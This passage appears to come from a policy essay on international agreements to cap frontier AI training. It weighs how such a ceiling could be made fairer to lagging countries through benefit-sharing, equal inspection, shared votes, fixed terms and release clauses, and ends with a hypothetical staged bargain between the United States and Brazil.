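A pause preserves the leaders' advantage only if everyone pauses, because rivals catch up if American companies stop alone. A universal pause would keep the gap between the best models and the rest as it was on the day the rule began. For users, the size of that gap would depend on how good open models were that day. For a country that wanted to build its own models, a low limit on capability would keep the gap in place for as long as the rule lasted.

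The arithmetic alone doesn't prove that an unrestrained race would be worse for followers, as supporters of a pause might argue. If training runs grow fourfold a year on both sides, a country whose runs are 5,000 times smaller stays about six years behind. But its own models keep improving, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for each ability. Many governments could reasonably prefer continued progress at a constant lag to a ceiling.

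The race becomes much worse for those who are behind if AI speeds up AI research, because progress then depends on how good a developer's models already are. A company whose models doubled the speed of its research would gain an extra year of progress on its rivals every year. Amodei's speed limits are meant to prevent a runaway version of this. Being ahead would be no advantage if the race ended in a superintelligence that nobody could control. If its builder could control it, Scher and colleagues think between one and ten people might have that control, and everyone else might never catch up.

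A government's expectations for AI will therefore largely determine which danger it fears more. If it thinks AI will remain an ordinary technology, it has good reason to refuse a low ceiling, because it would be giving up growth to prevent something it considers unlikely. If it expects superintelligence within a few years, even an unfair ceiling may be better than none.

A low ceiling also becomes less fair the longer states take to agree on it, because the models the leaders would keep are getting stronger. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence much. Amodei now wants companies to wait before they use a new model to develop the next one, so he evidently thinks new models could soon advance it much more. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do this, a treaty would have to control how people use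 existing models as well as limit the training of new ones. Most of the controls on use would fall on the leaders, which would make the treaty fairer to everyone else but harder for the leaders to accept.

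## Terms that could make such a norm fairer

A country asked to give up superintelligence could reasonably want something in return, and some assurance of getting it. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons took on binding duties at once, in exchange for promises with no deadline and no means of enforcement. Those drafting AI rules can still choose other terms. Five terms would address particular failures of the nuclear bargain: a share in the benefits, equal inspection, a vote on the limits, renewal after a fixed period, and release from duties if the countries leading in AI break theirs.

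### A share in the benefits

The NPT affirmed every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology, but suppliers then decided who could buy what. Benefit-sharing in AI would give states that accept limits a share in the technology's uses, income or computing power. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) builds a plan around this idea and takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear help.

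Under the Chips for Peace proposal, member countries would regulate their own frontier models to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the gains, especially with members in the Global South. All members would keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous models away from countries that stayed outside. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

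O'Keefe accepts that many people in the Global South think the IAEA's aid programmes fell short, so he wants recipients to say what they want and help shape the whole package from the start. One country might choose cheap access to models, another cash or help adapting models to local needs. But the plan would not ban superintelligence. The leaders could keep developing frontier AI under shared safety rules, and O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join.

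*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts what a leader in AI could share into resources for building AI, access to finished models, and money. Sharing these would spread the danger to very different degrees.

| What the leader shares | Does it spread the danger? | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Very little, unless the recipient spends it on a large training run | Not once it has paid |
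| Use of a model that stays on the company's servers | Somewhat, through misuse | At any time |
| Rented computing power | Somewhat, though the provider can watch for large training runs | At any time |
| Chips | Yes, if there are enough to break the ceiling | Only with the host's cooperation |
| Model weights | Yes, because the recipient can copy them and remove safeguards | No |
| Know-how about training frontier models | Yes, more than anything else, because it helps people build stronger models | No |

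Some know-how is much safer. Teaching a health ministry to test the models it buys does not help anyone build a superintelligence.

Money is the only item in the table that is both fairly safe to give and hard to take back. But rich countries have a poor record of paying. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. They also describe the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and reserved the rest for its non-profit, but it has since dropped the cap. Before accepting any limits, a country should therefore ask for money to be placed in an account that the leader does not control.

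Some kinds of generous access can undermine restraint. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology draws a lagging state into a race by narrowing the gap enough that winning seems possible. Promising that state a share of the income should have the opposite effect if it trusts the promise, because losing the race would then do it less harm.

The danger of sharing chips depends on the ceiling, and if the ceiling is low, even a modest gift of chips needs close inspection. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, a shared centre with 2,000 of them could pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ in under a week, but would take about 150 years to reach Waslekar's 10²⁸.

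Recipients have their own reasons for caution. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leader could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for a deal. For example, an offer to lift the new chip licence requirement for Brazil would only return the country to its position in October 2026. A leader could also wait until another country's public services depended on the leader's models, then threaten to cut off access.

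Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. If they are right, a leading country owes other countries some benefits even without an agreement, and should not cut off a hospital's AI because the hospital's government broke a rule on AI training. They also distinguish the claim to benefit from the claim to a say in how the technology is governed, so generous aid would not settle the complaint about exclusion.

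For most developing countries, help with using AI is probably worth more than help with building it. Grigorian points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy, but that adopting the technology is still within reach. Cost remains a barrier, since a year of ChatGPT's paid version in early 2025 cost $240, at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access. Cables and electricity, which don't make AI more dangerous, might help them more than a free subscription.

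### Shared laboratories and computing centres

A shared laboratory would give countries that are not leading AI development a part in the research as well as its results, so they could influence the direction of that development. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop models and distribute them to people whom companies underserve. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) went further by proposing a treaty-based laboratory to develop advanced AI and a mechanism for dividing the benefits among members.

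However, MAGIC would choose its researchers partly by security checks, which could keep out people from the countries it is meant to include. The laboratory might also build the system that people fear. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

Waslekar's version is safer because it would work on science, health and climate. He compares his Global AI Accelerator to ITER, the international nuclear fusion project, and would add training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. In November 2026, participants at the Bridgetown summit asked for regional pools of chips, which are more modest still. A pool could run existing models for several countries at once, and inspectors could watch one large site more easily than dozens of small ones. Its members would need to agree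 in advance on who gets computing time, or the host country would probably get most of it.

### Equal inspection

The NPT lets the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their sites to open to inspectors. An AI agreement could instead make inspection depend on a data centre's size, whichever country it is in. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists what an agency like the IAEA could certify: the computing used in training, the model's type and size, whether it had been safety-tested, and any declared limits on its use.

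MIRI's draft partly does this. Every member would have to register its large clusters of chips and update the register at least every 90 days. But the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, while other members would mostly depend on what those two chose to share. Those two would also keep their veto over challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. That rule would let Kenya or Brazil challenge a leader, although no member of the chemical convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

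Equal inspection carries a safety risk, because inspectors from many countries might take home training methods that would help others build the systems the agreement forbids. Ideally, chips would prove how much computing they had done without revealing anything else, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the metering and privacy-preserving checks this would require do not yet exist at the necessary standard. For now, inspectors from every member could count chips and read power meters, while a small vetted team examined the code. This would not be fully equal, but the same rule would apply in every member country.

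### A vote on thresholds and exemptions

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to the NPT, and importing countries have no vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The power to change the rules would matter even more for AI, because better methods keep changing what developers can build under a given limit.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a fairer procedure. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, and the result binds every member. An AI agreement could require the leading AI countries and a majority of the other members to approve any higher ceiling or exemption. The United States and China could not then agree between themselves to let their own companies exceed the ceiling.

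Requiring the broader vote would slow changes to the ceiling. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, developers would get three times as much out of the same number of operations after a year of debate about lowering it. Members could keep the thirty-day emergency power in MIRI's draft but require the broader vote to make a change permanent. They would also face pressure over their votes, as states did in 1995.

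### Renewal after a fixed period

A fixed term would give members of an AI agreement the kind of deadline that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995. Finke, who studied how arms and environmental treaties end, recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

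Finke assumes the members are the NATO states and China, so developing countries would gain leverage only if they joined too. The arrangement also favours those who want the limits to end, because they need only prevent agreement. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might be too short.

A fixed term also encourages a race when it expires, as Finke acknowledges. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year buying chips and preparing a huge training run to start the day after. The members could reduce this risk by raising the ceiling in steps, and by keeping inspections and limits on chip purchases for a year or more after expiry. A few months would not be enough, since the fastest builder so far finished a frontier data centre in about four months.

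A better solution would put the time limit on the leaders' privileges and leave the ban in force. Council seats, vetoes and control of exemptions could expire every five years unless a majority of the other members renewed them. Those members could then withhold a privilege without letting anyone race for superintelligence. The leaders might respond by leaving, so the other members would have to use this power sparingly.

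### Release if the leaders break their word

No court or agency can issue a binding ruling that a nuclear-weapon state has broken Article VI, and a dissatisfied party's main remedy is to leave the NPT. General treaty law lets states suspend a treaty after another party seriously breaches it, but states usually disagree about whether such a breach has occurred. An AI agreement could name the events that release states from their obligations, such as a payment 60 days late, a refused inspection or a training run above the ceiling.

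Under MIRI's draft, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council then decides, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Having an independent panel decide would be fairer.

Release clauses can destroy an agreement if a single breach frees every member from all its duties. Members should therefore be released in stages. A missed payment could free other members from enforcing export controls or accepting new inspection rules, but leave the ban on superintelligence in place. If the United States failed to pay for a computing centre, Brazil would gain nothing from a right to build a dangerous system, but it could put pressure on the United States by no longer helping with enforcement.

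A leader's training run above the ceiling is harder to handle. Members might need to suspend more of the agreement, and a false alarm could then set off the race they were trying to prevent. The panel would have to rule within days, and the other leader would probably act on its own intelligence anyway. Finke would also let any state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Partial release gives an aggrieved state an option short of withdrawal.

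### Would the leaders agree?

The leaders may refuse all of these terms, since neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to stop its companies from trying to build superintelligence. Benefit-sharing is probably the easiest term to get because it can win customers for the leaders' companies, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* also mentions. The two leaders would want to inspect each other anyway, so admitting other countries' inspectors would be a relatively small concession. They would probably resist votes and release clauses most, because these reduce their control.

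Some countries have bargaining power. The machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and American export controls depend on such allies. Malaysia hosts data centres, and India is a large market. Barbados has little to withhold unless it joins with other countries. No term would bind a state that had already built a superintelligence it could control, because it could stop paying and nobody could make it resume. The other parties therefore have to detect any breach before a state reaches that point.

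### A bargain between the United States and Brazil

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a common ceiling, and Brazil is negotiating with Washington over the terms on which it would join. Brazil has experience of mutual inspection through the nuclear agency it runs with Argentina. The dates and amounts in the hypothetical bargain below are illustrative.

| Stage | The United States | Brazil | What each can verify |
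|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | Stops training runs above the ceiling, registers its large data centres and pays two years of benefits into an account at a bank neither side controls | Names inspectors but accepts no limits yet | Brazil can confirm the deposit, visit registered sites, count chips and check power use |
| Months 7 to 12 | Delivers chips for a public computing centre in Brazil | Accepts the ceiling, registers its own large clusters and promises not to resell the chips | The United States can locate the chips and inspect how Brazil uses them |
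| Every later year | Keeps to the ceiling and tops up the account | Keeps to the ceiling and helps enforce chip controls | Both receive the same inspection reports |

The bank would pay Brazil every quarter without asking Washington. If the United States failed to top up the account, Brazil would keep receiving payments for up to two years. After 60 days, Brazil could also stop enforcing chip controls against other countries. If Brazil trained a model above the ceiling, it would lose future payments and chip deliveries, and inspectors would shut down the computing centre until Brazil complied. Software for hospitals and schools would keep running in either case.

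If the United States broke the ceiling or refused inspectors, Brazil would receive the whole balance at once and could suspend its other duties. Three arbitrators would settle any dispute about the facts within 30 days. Each side would name one, and the two governments would agree on the third before signing.

This arrangement protects Brazil's money fairly well, because the United States pays first and cannot stop the transfers, but it offers much less protection against a secret American project at a military site that the inspectors have never seen. To detect one, Brazil would have to rely on whistleblowers and Chinese intelligence.
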